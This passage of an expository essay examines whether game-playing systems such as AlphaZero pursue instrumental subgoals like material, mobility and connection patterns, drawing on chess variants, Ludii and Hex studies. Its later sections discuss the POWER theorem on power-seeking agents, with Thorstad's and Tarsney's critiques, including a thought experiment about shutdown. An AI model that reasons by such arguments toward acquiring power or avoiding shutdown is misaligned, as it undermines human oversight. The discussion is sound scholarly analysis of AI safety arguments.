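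According to the journal article, White stands better after this exchange if Black's pawn is on h6 but is losing if the pawn is not there, although the material is the same. Whether to give up a queen, usually worth nine points, for six points of material can therefore depend on a single pawn move. AlphaZero also made the preparatory bishop move before the sacrifice was possible, which comes close to the fourth grade of evidence, a plan of several moves. But this is a single line that the researchers chose, and Black could have avoided it. The network and the search also produced it together, so it does not show that the network plans by itself.

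The same concept produced a plan in which White offers a pawn by advancing it to b4, away from White's king on b1. The advance gains space and opens lines at a bad moment for Black, but it goes against two common principles by giving up material and exposing White's king. The grandmaster called it "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which considerations matter in a position, and that AlphaZero combines these considerations more freely.

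The word "space" is partly the researchers' interpretation, and it may only roughly match what AlphaZero gives up material for. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind the queen sacrifice and the b4 plan was positively linked to Stockfish's score for White's space, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture all of it. Another reason for caution is that they took their vectors from deep layers. In the chess network studied in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper ones.

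### Nine changes to the rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues looked for rule changes that would make chess more interesting. They trained a separate AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine variants, most of which alter a single rule, using the same settings and one million training steps each time. The experiment also tests whether a piece's value depends on its usefulness.

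For each set of rules, the researchers had AlphaZero play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. From positions in these games they estimated piece values in pawns, using the same kind of formula that McGrath and colleagues later fitted to the output of AlphaZero's value head. For the variants, the formula predicts the actual result of the game, using a constant and one weight for each type of piece except the king. The values therefore show how strongly an extra piece was associated with winning when AlphaZero played itself, and are only indirect evidence of what the network represents.

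| Rules | What changes | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins the game | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns lose their initial two-square move | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move one or two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
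| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The largest shifts come from the rules that make pawns more mobile. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen. In classical chess, a white pawn on the fourth rank needs four moves to get there, but in Torpedo chess it needs only two, so Black has half as much time to stop it. In 28.7% of the Torpedo games, a pawn promoted with a two-square move.

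Since a pawn always counts as 1 in the table, an increase in its value appears as a fall in the values of the other pieces. In Torpedo chess, the knight, bishop and queen each fall by about a quarter, as one would expect if they had kept their value and the pawn had become about a third more valuable. The rook falls by 36%, but its classical figure of 5.63 may be too high. Most systems of piece values put the rook between 4.5 and 5.5, and the estimate is lower than 5.63 in all nine variants.

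Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one point in classical chess but, by the values in the table, gains 0.2 points in Pawn-sideways chess. AlphaZero's play changed accordingly, and Tomašev and colleagues say that it often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in that variant.

A new move can also add value without being played often. The new two-square pawn moves made up only 2.4% of all moves in Torpedo chess. Vladimir Kramnik, who assessed the games for this study too, noticed that each side arranged its pawns to discourage the other from playing them. Some of the pawn's extra value therefore comes from the threat of the new move.

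However, a piece's value doesn't depend only on how many moves it can make. In Pawn one square chess, where pawns lose the double move, the queen's value in pawns rises by about 1%, while the values of the rook, bishop and knight fall slightly. All four would be expected to rise if losing that option made pawns worth less. Each pawn can use the double move only once in classical chess, so losing it may make little difference over a whole game.

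Stalemate=win changes the objective of the game but not the legal moves. A stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. It is a draw in classical chess, and making it a win for the player who delivers it changes what some pieces can achieve at the end of a game. For example, two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, so six points of material are usually worth only a draw. Under the new rule, the two knights can win by stalemate. A king and pawn also beat a lone king in some positions that used to be drawn.

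The rule change has little effect on the average piece values. All four are lower than in classical chess, which would make sense if a single extra pawn now wins more often. But Tomašev and colleagues describe the values as similar to the classical ones, and they give no margins of error. The rook's value again falls the most, but its classical value is the least reliable. Kramnik found the openings and middlegames much the same, and the defending side could usually avoid the endings that the new rule had turned into losses.

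King safety remained important when the rules removed castling, the usual way to move the king away from the centre in a single move. In the variant without castling, AlphaZero often walks the king to safety. In its main line after White opens with the king's pawn, for example, Black's king goes from e8 to f8 and then g7. When the rules banned castling only for the first ten moves, AlphaZero tended to play slower positions and castled soon after the ban ended. Training thus led to a safe king by different routes, which is better evidence that king safety is useful in chess than a habit of castling would be.

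### Pieces that no longer matter

A player with an overwhelming advantage needs no more material, so a program that values pieces only as a means to winning should start to give them up needlessly in such positions. In Self-capture chess, where players can capture their own pieces, AlphaZero made such captures in 52.5% of games. Most removed a pawn, often to open a line for an attack. About 1% removed its queen, and Tomašev and colleagues found that these queen captures were mostly unnecessary moves in positions that were already winning.

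AlphaZero had no reason to avoid giving up its queen in a won position, because training rewarded it only for the result and not for winning quickly. If the expected result is close to +1 with or without the queen, the search has almost no basis for preferring to keep it. A player who valued the queen for its own sake would have kept it.

AlphaZero likewise did not prioritize checkmate. In Stalemate=win chess, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate, which also scored as a win. In one game, White had a clearly winning position and a strong check available on move 56, but played a slower move and did not give checkmate until move 112.

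### Estimates and goals

Each variant had its own AlphaZero, so the experiment shows that the training procedure produces different piece values under different rules, not that a trained network revises its values when the rules change. A network trained on classical chess would start a game of Torpedo chess with the move preferences and evaluations it learned from classical chess. The search would use the new rules and might correct some of the resulting mistakes, but the value head would probably keep undervaluing pawns until further training changed it.

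The opening moves suggest how strongly a network's move choices depend on the rules it trained on. At the start of a Pawn one square game, the policy head trained for that variant assigns 60% of its probability to four quiet pawn moves, while the policy head trained on classical chess assigns them only 13%.

The sacrifices are more informative about a single trained system, because AlphaZero gives up material in one position that it would keep in another while the network and the rules stay the same. This makes it unlikely that training gave it a fixed preference for keeping material, at least in positions similar to those in its self-play games.

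It is harder to say whether AlphaZero has goals in any richer sense. The formula that Tomašev and colleagues fitted also passes the test at the start of this section, because its value for a knight falls from 3.05 pawns to 2.25 when the rules make pawns stronger. Yet the formula has only six weights, and nobody would say it has goals. Any accurate estimate of the chances of winning will give less weight to a piece that has become less useful, whether or not the system producing the estimate has goals.

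AlphaZero differs from the formula because it acts on its estimates. It moves the bishop to g5, Black weakens the king's position, and the queen sacrifice becomes possible. That is enough to call the weakened king an instrumental subgoal of the whole program. But the network may not have represented the later sacrifice when it first considered the bishop move. The concept vectors cannot show whether it did, because the researchers fitted them to positions along a line that the search had already found.

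## Whether more available moves help in every game

AlphaZero often gives up material to make its pieces more active, but every version described so far learned to win some form of chess. Instrumental convergence is a claim about many terminal objectives, so mobility counts as an example only if it also helps in other games and under other scoring rules.

### An extra move and a perfect player

One version of the claim is a theorem about two-player games that must end, in which both players see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss. If a rule change gives White one more legal move in some position and alters nothing else, the value of the game to White under perfect play cannot fall.

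To see why, suppose a White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When White is to move, the position is worth as much as the best position White can reach. When Black is to move, it is worth as much as the worst position for White that Black can reach. If White has two moves, worth −1 and 0, the position is worth 0. Adding a third move worth −1 changes nothing, because White can ignore it, while adding one worth +1 raises the position's value to +1. In general, if *V* is the old value and *v* is the value of the new move, the new value is max(*V*, *v*), which is never below *V*. Earlier positions cannot lose value either, because raising one number in a list never lowers the list's maximum or minimum.

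The theorem assumes that White already had a legal move in that position. Otherwise the game may have ended there, and the new move would let it continue instead of ending with that result. The theorem also assumes perfect play, because a weaker player might choose the new move by mistake.

The theorem covers only adding one move to an existing set, so it doesn't justify a mobility score, which compares positions whose moves may have nothing in common. A position with 40 legal moves can be worse than one with 20 if the best of the 20 is not among the 40.

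### Two endings where the count misleads

In one chess endgame, White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king defends its own pawn while attacking the other. Both players have five legal moves, all with the king, so neither is ahead in mobility. But if White is to move, all five moves leave the e4 pawn undefended. Black captures it and wins by promoting the remaining pawn. If Black is to move, White wins in the same way. Chess players call this mutual zugzwang, a position in which whoever must move loses.

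If the rules let White alone pass, White would win instead of losing, so one useful extra option would change the result. A sixth king move that abandoned the pawn, as the other five do, would increase White's mobility, but White would still lose.

The other ending has a white king on c6, a white queen on h7 and a black king on a8, with White to move. Here are three of White's options.

| White's move | Black's legal moves afterwards | Result with best play |
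|---|---|---|
| Queen to b7 | 0 | Checkmate, White wins |
| Queen to c7 | 0 | Stalemate, a draw |
| Queen to g7 | 1 | White gives checkmate next move |

The first two moves both reduce Black's mobility to zero, yet one wins and the other only draws. Black also does better with no legal move than with one. If Black had an extra pawn on h5, queen to c7 would no longer be stalemate. Black would have to advance the pawn, and White would give checkmate on b7. More material and an additional legal move would therefore cost Black the draw. (In the variant where stalemate wins, queen to c7 would win as well.)

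These endings show that mobility is not valuable in every position, but it could still be a good guide in most of them.

### Mobility in master games

In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater counted the legal moves available to each player in 78 chess games that one side had won by move 40. The games came from tournaments and matches played from 1914 to 1933. On average the winners had more legal moves, and the difference grew as the game went on.

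He then took 380 games in which neither side had won material by move 20. For these he compared the average result with White's advantage in mobility, *M*, scaled to run from −1 to +1. The points lay close to a straight line:

average result = 0.086 + 1.658*M*

With equal mobility, White's average result was slightly positive. At *M* = 0.1 the line gives 0.25, about the same as the 0.27 that Slater found when White was a pawn ahead at move 20.

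Mobility was much less useful for predicting single games. Slater measured the errors in points per hundred games. His figures fit a scale on which mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point and mistaking it for a loss counts as two. Random guessing would give an error of 89 points per hundred games if White wins, draws and Black wins were equally common, as they nearly were here. Ranking the games by mobility at move 20 lowered the error to 63 points, and adding material lowered it to 55. Slater called the efficiency "rather low", but pointed out that later mistakes often change the result of a game, which limits any prediction made at move 20.

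Slater also found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, which he measured by the squares in the opponent's half that a player could deny to the opponent. The exact definition of mobility may not matter much, since Hartmann reports that counts of legal moves and of attacked squares are highly correlated across 60,177 positions from grandmaster games.

Slater suggested that a computer might play tolerable chess by maximising its advantage in mobility, apart from immediate tactics. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing raised several doubts about his paper in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared this inference to finding that successful men send more shirts to the laundry and concluding that sending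 more shirts brings success. Stumpers added that masters such as Alekhine had succeeded with openings that did little to increase their mobility.

Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage. This favors his view, but some hidden strength in the position could produce first the mobility and later the win. He chose games with level material, which rules out a material advantage as the cause but not other strengths. Turing's objection also applies to AlphaZero's value head, which can learn to assign high values to symptoms of winning as well as causes.

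A chess experiment gives some evidence that having more available moves helps a player win. Levene and Fenner's *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* describes a program by Beal and Smith that searched a fixed number of moves ahead and gave each final position a random score. The program played better when it searched deeper, although the scores contained no chess knowledge.

Mobility is a likely explanation. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program looks at each of its own moves and every reply, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of *n* such scores averages 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.17 for five replies and 0.05 for twenty, so the program tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies. With a deeper search, it also tends to keep many moves for itself, because the highest of *n* scores averages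 *n*/(*n* + 1). It does this even though nobody gave it mobility as an aim and no part of it calculates mobility.

Some engines do pursue mobility explicitly. The Chess Programming Wiki describes one, OliThink, whose evaluation consists only of material and mobility.

### Mobility across many games

Slater speculated that mobility might be an advantage in many other contests, "from draughts to war". Researchers can test this for games through general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without human advice.

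Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, built mobility into such a program under the name "control". For a game between Red and Black, it is

*C* = (*m*_red − *m*_black) / max(*m*_red + *m*_black)

where *m* is a player's number of legal moves and the program estimates the maximum from a sample of positions. If Red has 12 moves, Black has 8 and the largest total in the sample is 40, then *C* = 0.1.

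The program combines control with an estimate of the payoff and the chance that the game is about to end:

*v* = *T* × *P* + (1 − *T*) × [*S*_C × (50 + 50*C*) + *S*_P × *P*]

*P* is the estimated payoff on a scale from 0 to 100, and *T* is the estimated probability that the game is over. The weights *S*_C and *S*_P add up to 1 and depend on how steadily control and payoff change from one position to the next. *P* counts more by itself as the game nears its end.

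Clune's example is cylinder checkers, in which the sides of the board join up and the score depends on the difference in pieces. The program derived from the rules that each extra piece adds 10 points to the payoff. From randomly played games, it estimated that an ordinary piece adds 0.042 to control and a king 0.087. With 40 moves left, *T* is only 0.003, and the weights are 0.659 for control and 0.341 for payoff. Being one ordinary piece ahead then raises the program's estimate for Red from 50 to about 54.8. About 3.4 points of the increase come from the payoff and 1.4 from the additional mobility, so the program values a piece partly as a means to having more moves.

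The program derives the sign of the payoff features from the rules. It compares two imaginary final positions that differ in only one feature, such as an extra red piece, and checks which has the higher payoff. In a version of checkers where players try to lose their pieces, this test would give extra pieces a negative value. But the formula always treats control as good. Clune (2011) reports that programs from the project came first or second in three consecutive annual competitions. This shows that the assumption works reasonably well in practice, but the programs had other strengths, so the results don't isolate the effect of mobility.

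Even the effect of having no legal moves depends on the game. A player who cannot move loses in ordinary checkers, draws in chess if not in check, and wins in give-away checkers.

Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) made a much broader comparison in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, using 695 games from Ludii, a collection of mostly traditional board games in a common format. All the games had at least two players taking turns and no hidden information, though some used dice. For each game, they set programs with different preferences against one another. For example, one program tried only to have more legal moves, and another tried only to have fewer. All the programs looked two moves ahead.

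| What the program counts | Average wins when it seeks more | Average wins when it seeks less | Games where seeking more is the single best preference | Games where seeking less is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pieces | 62.1% | 39.9% | 181 | 12 |
| Its legal moves | 57.8% | 43.6% | 65 | 13 |
| Its legal moves with different destinations | 57.6% | 44.7% | 53 | 6 |
| Its own pieces, weighted by closeness to the centre | 54.5% | 44.6% | 37 | 13 |
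| Nothing | 48.5% | – | 0 | – |

On average, having more legal moves helps and having fewer hurts, roughly as a moderate form of instrumental convergence would predict. Material does better than mobility on both measures. The preference for pieces near the centre also rewards having more pieces, so its result is not a clean test of positional control.

In 13 games, preferring fewer legal moves worked better than any other preference, and in 12 games preferring fewer pieces did. Stephenson and colleagues do not name the games, but the 12 probably include some where the aim is to lose one's pieces. These counts probably understate how often fewer is better, because they exclude games where having fewer beat having more but some unrelated preference did better still.

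Whether mobility or another preference works best depends on a game's rules, and can be predicted from them to some degree. The researchers trained a model to estimate each preference's success from the rules alone, and tested it only on games left out of its training. Choosing the preference with the highest estimate would win 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 62.1% for always seeking material.

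This is the most direct evidence here that material and mobility serve different objectives, but it has limits. The programs are weak because they search only two moves ahead, and a preference that helps a weak program may not help a strong one. The 695 games are also not a random sample of possible games, since people designed them to be enjoyable and many belong to the same families, including 88 related to mancala.

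### The POWER theorem

One can also ask what holds for most possible objectives instead of studying a sample of games. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In these models, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, given by a reward function. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state.

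They define the POWER of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and *V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect to collect from *s* under that function. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the value from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

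Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move at once to either of two other states and stay there, it will choose the better one, so POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, POWER is 3/4. These averages, *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* choices, are also why Beal and Smith's random scores favored positions with more moves.

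POWER measures only how much an agent could achieve on average, so Turner and colleagues use a second argument to show what it will do. In their example, an agent at a fork can go left to one permanent outcome, L, or go right and choose among three, A, B and C. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it goes to the outcome with the highest reward.

If the rewards are 4 for L, 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, going left is best. Swapping the rewards of L and A makes going right best. The same swap turns every arrangement that favors left into one that favors right, and no two arrangements turn into the same one, so left can't be best in more arrangements than right.

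Four different rewards can be arranged at this fork in 24 ways. The highest is at L in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so the larger side is optimal with probability 18/24 = 3/4.

The theorem covers environments far too large to count this way. If one side of a fork contains a copy of the other's permanent outcomes, that side is optimal for at least as many arrangements of any given rewards as the other. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one final state, whereas staying alive keeps many others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

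An action can lead to more POWER and still usually not be optimal, so the conclusion is not true by definition. In one small example environment, the action leading to a state with POWER 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action leading to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Why the theorem does not cover chess

Chess has one fixed reward function. Rearranging its rewards would reassign wins, draws and losses among the final positions, so some checkmates would count as losses and some stalemates as wins. The theorem's conclusion holds for most of these rearrangements, but real chess might be an exception. Suppose a player can give checkmate now but will lose if the game continues. Checkmate leads to one final position, while playing on could lead to thousands. Most rearrangements would therefore make it better to play on, even though checkmate is the only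 good move under the real rules.

The argument from swapping rewards also needs the environment to stay the same when the rewards change, which it would not with a good chess opponent. An opponent with fixed habits could count as part of the environment, like Pac-Man's ghosts, but a good one responds to the rewards. If two final positions exchanged their values, the opponent would start to aim for different ones.

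Suppose that in the fork, the opponent chooses among A, B and C after the player goes right. The opponent will pick the lowest reward of the three, so going right is best only if L has the lowest reward of all. This happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the probability that going right is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The value of options depends on who chooses among them, which is one reason to measure mobility as the difference between the two players' numbers of available moves.

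The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and AlphaZero does not play optimally. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

### Objections and a partial defence

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such theorems reveal little about how an actual system will behave. He separates two claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that something would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. The Ludii results support only the first claim, since Stephenson and colleagues told each program what to pursue. The studies of AlphaZero bear on the second, but only for a single family of games.

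He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design a system. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so a result about most possible rewards may be weak evidence about the ones they will choose. This objection clearly applies to AlphaZero, whose designers took its reward from the rules of chess. Another of his objections is that simple reinforcement learning, meaning learning from rewards, is a poor model of agents clever enough to disempower humanity. That applies less well to AlphaZero, which is a reinforcement learning system and only has to win at chess.

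Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the point about rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, so rearranging them does not tell us what it will do. The theorem would be more informative if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearrangements, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume this about agents that can learn values and are trained in reasonably well-chosen environments.

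Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. He seems to be right about chess, because we can't learn whether mobility helps to win the actual game by counting rearranged rewards.

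His other objection is a thought experiment about shutdown. He replaces the single state in which an agent is off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so Dreamland would be a simple way to make agents harmless. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but they would then have to give up the method of counting states.

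In some blocked chess positions, neither player can make progress, and the kings can move among hundreds of arrangements that are all draws. A chess player would count these as one outcome, and a well-trained value head should give them all about the same value. Counting them as separate options would make the position seem to offer more possibilities than it does.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends a more limited version of convergence, partly in reply to Thorstad's earlier paper. He considers agents with random preferences among several outcomes. Each agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends with one of the outcomes. He compares two situations by the outcome probabilities an agent could bring about in each.

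If one situation offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger one because, much as with an extra chess move, adding options cannot lower the value of the best one. If the larger situation extends the smaller in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Tarsney also considers a looser comparison, closer to Turner's, in which the larger situation contains only a rearranged copy of the smaller. In that case, the result is only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger situation as the smaller.

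Tarsney argues that the first two results matter, even though they may seem obvious, because they imply that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a situation with more options. The agent certainly will if the situation extends its options in every direction and the risk is small enough. A chess player who sacrifices a pawn for active pieces makes a similar trade.

But Tarsney concedes that real choices seldom give an agent new options without taking others away. He also argues that no general measure of power can rank every pair of situations without information about the agent's goals, although the predictions improve for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Chess players face such trade-offs on almost every move. Moving a rook to an open file gives it more squares but gives up the right to castle with it. Advancing a pawn gains space, but the pawn can never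 go back. Each move gives up some possibilities the player could have kept, so the general theorem cannot rank the resulting position against the alternative. AlphaZero's value head can compare the two positions because it was trained on the results of chess games.

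## Hex: which comes first, the search or the network's concepts

Hex is a two-player board game played on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells. Black owns the top and bottom edges, and White owns the left and right. Players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the first to connect their two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Players never move or capture stones. A draw is impossible because a player can completely block the other only by completing their own chain.

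Material and mobility, the two aims that helped most often in the Ludii games, have no direct counterpart in Hex. The players' stone counts never differ by more than one, so there is no material to win. Both players choose from the same empty cells, so neither can have more legal moves than the other. If AlphaZero learns intermediate aims in Hex, they must concern how the stones are arranged.

### A bridge

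The columns of a 9x9 board run from a to i, and the rows run from 1 to 9, top to bottom. The grid is slanted, so a cell away from the edges touches six others. For example, f5 touches e5, g5, f4, f6, g4 and e6.

Suppose Black has stones on f4 and e6. They don't touch, but the empty cells e5 and f5 each touch both of them. If White takes one of these cells, Black can take the other to connect the stones. Hex players call this pattern a bridge. It is the simplest virtual connection, meaning a link that a player can complete even if the opponent moves first.

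A solid chain from top to bottom needs at least nine stones on this board, but four can be enough to guarantee one. With stones on g2, f4, e6 and d8, Black has three bridges, and the stones at either end can each reach the edge through two cells. If White plays in any of these five gaps, Black can close it by playing in the gap's other cell.

A bridge brings no reward by itself and helps Black only if Black can extend it to both edges. In Rex, a variant in which the player who completes a chain loses, the same bridge would usually hurt Black. Connection patterns therefore play much the same role in Hex as piece values do in chess.

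### Nine patterns and two kinds of test

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined an AlphaZero-style program for nine patterns from human writing on Hex strategy. The program uses the strongest of about 200 small networks that Jones (2021) trained for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, on boards from 3x3 to 9x9, to study how playing strength depends on computing power. The network has eight layers of 512 units, and the program uses a search tree of 64 nodes for each move. As Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program capable of perfect play on a 9x9 board.

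| Group | Patterns | What they tell a player | Versions probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Stones in the interior can connect in more than one way | Short-term and long-term |
| Edge | Edge template | A single stone is sure of reaching an edge | Short-term |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Whether an attacker advancing along an edge will be stopped or break through | Short-term |
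| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | A move here is wasted | Long-term |

A pattern is short-term if using it is enough to win the game, usually because its stones already connect to the player's edges. Otherwise it is long-term. A bridge can be either, depending on the rest of the board. A cell is dead if the colour that fills it cannot affect the result, and captured if a player can make it dead.

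For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards for training and testing linear probes. They placed the pattern at random on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For boards without the pattern, they used the same stones but scattered the ones that had formed it. As a control, they trained a second set of probes on boards whose cells had been randomly shuffled, in the same way for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their geometry means nothing in Hex. "Selectivity" is the accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy on the shuffled ones, so accuracies of 95% and 60% (invented figures) would give a selectivity of 35 percentage points.

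The behavioural tests check whether the program acts on a pattern when the game depends on it. The researchers made 100 boards for each pattern. On a board for the bridge, Black might have solid lines of stones on f1 to f4 and e6 to e9, while White has a5 to d5 and g5 to i5. White plays e5. Black can then win at once with f5, but if Black plays anywhere else, White wins by playing f5. The researchers gave such positions both to the policy head alone and to the full program with its search. For dead and captured cells, they let the program play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled the cell.

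### The order of events

By the end of training, the program could use all seven positive patterns to win. The network also encoded them, with high selectivity for the short-term versions and slightly lower selectivity for the long-term ones.

Lovering and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests and the probes on 21 checkpoints. The program began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and the full program's pass rate rose before that of the policy head alone. They counted a score as improved from the first checkpoint where it was 5% above its starting level. For most patterns, behavioural scores improved before probe scores, and both levelled off near the end of training. The ladder patterns were exceptions, which the probes detected easily, perhaps because ladders lie along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

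The researchers conclude that the search seems to discover the patterns first, and the network then learns them by training on the search results. The opposite order was also possible, because the value head learns from the results of games and might have come to recognise bridges before the search could exploit them.

On the example board, a search can defend a bridge even though nothing in the program represents one. Any simulation in which Black plays f5 ends there, with a win for Black under the rules. If Black plays elsewhere, the search can find White's winning reply. The program therefore plays f5, much as Dennett's chess program brought its queen out early without a stored goal of doing so.

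But the search still depends on the network. After White plays e5, the example board has 65 empty cells, more than a 64-node tree can cover, so the search may miss f5 if the policy head gives it very little probability. This may help explain why the study found that the right moves' scores rose more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves before the program chose those moves reliably. For the bridge, the program began to respond reliably about 60% of the way through training. "Search first" therefore describes when the program could use a pattern and when a probe could read it, and doesn't mean that the search worked out the pattern without the network's help.

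The study's percentages also appear to count checkpoints, which Jones saved at intervals that grew exponentially with the computing power used. If each checkpoint had used twice as much computation as the one before, the tenth of twenty would come after only about a thousandth of the total. This does not change the order of events, but it makes "halfway through training" sound later than it was. The study also compares a probe's accuracy with the pass rate on a set of puzzles, and a 5% rise need not mean the same amount of learning on both.

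### How the network stores what the search finds

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that what a search learns about one position does not carry over to others, whereas a neural network can generalise. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) combined the two in a training method, also using 9x9 Hex. They developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero. A tree search acts as the "expert" and a network as its "apprentice", which learns to reproduce the search's choices and then guides the next round of searches.

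The apprentice's loss has the same form as the policy term in AlphaZero's. Each move contributes its share of the simulations times −log of the probability the network gives it. Suppose White has just attacked a bridge and 60 of 64 simulations go to the cell that completes it, a share of 0.94. That cell would contribute about 3.7 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.02, but only about 0.1 at a probability of 0.90. Training therefore pushes the network strongly towards the reply, and similar corrections follow whenever a search saves a bridge elsewhere on the board. The network can then suggest the reply at once in positions that no search has examined.

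Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. Playing without any search, the final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When a network trained this way guided the search, it won 97% of games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

Jones measured a similar trade-off between training and search. On the 9x9 board, using ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play, until the search was down to a single node. This fits the idea that training teaches the network to do what the search would otherwise do, although Jones measured overall playing strength, not particular patterns.

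The program that Lovering and colleagues studied had more to learn than most, because its network receives the board as a plain list of cells, with no indication of which ones touch, and a bridge fits on a 9x9 board in 176 places. For each cell, the researchers checked which other cells had the most similar first-layer weights. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, these were nearly always the cell's true neighbours. The match with the true layout began to improve only after the program had started to do better on the behavioural tests.

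### Where the patterns sit in the network

Probes detected long-term patterns best in the middle layers and short-term patterns best in the final layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency. Lovering and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. Recognising a short-term pattern usually requires checking that its stones connect all the way to the edges, which may take more layers of computation. A short-term pattern also bears directly on the next move, so the network may represent it close to the output.

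They see a similar arrangement in the chess results of McGrath and colleagues, where probes detected check best in the higher layers and material imbalance mostly in the lower ones. The comparison is informal because the chess study did not sort its concepts into short-term and long-term.

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" can imply more planning than the probes establish. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) summarises the finding as "short-term endgame planning" in the final layers and "long-term planning concepts" in the middle ones. But the long-term and short-term versions of a bridge differ only in whether its stones already connect to the edges, and a network could recognise both without working out a sequence of moves.

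### Wasted moves

The program never fully mastered the negative patterns. At the end of training, it still filled a dead or captured cell in about 25% of the tests. The probes' selectivity for these patterns was also lower.

In one self-play game of Hex, AlphaZero valued two moves above 0.98 and gave a higher probability to the one that prolonged the game than to the one that won immediately. According to Lovering and colleagues, this is probably because the loss function does not reward winning quickly. MoHex, by contrast, is explicitly instructed to connect its stones as quickly as possible. The same explanation fits AlphaZero's needless queen captures in Self-capture chess.

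On this account, the program avoids wasted moves only to the extent that they could change the result, as expected of an instrumental subgoal. The low selectivity also allows a less interesting explanation, that the network is simply poor at recognising dead cells. Counting wasted moves separately in games already decided and games still in doubt would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Reading a pattern and using it

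The Hex study tested whether a linear probe could find a pattern in the program's network and whether the program could use the same pattern in play. McGrath and colleagues had shown that AlphaZero's network carried information about mobility in chess, but not that the program could act on it. In Hex, the two tests were passed at different times, and for part of training the program could use a bridge more reliably than the probe could find one. A probe's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that a program's play does not depend on it.

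Passing both tests does not establish that the activations a probe reads produce the move. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, such as checking whether failing to recognise a bridge on a particular board leads to a mistake there. Their tests of the positive patterns can also all be solved by stopping a chain that is about to win, so a program that only detected an immediate loss would pass. The tests show that the program will defend a bridge when the game depends on it, but they don't measure whether it tries to build bridges earlier, when they are useful but not yet decisive.

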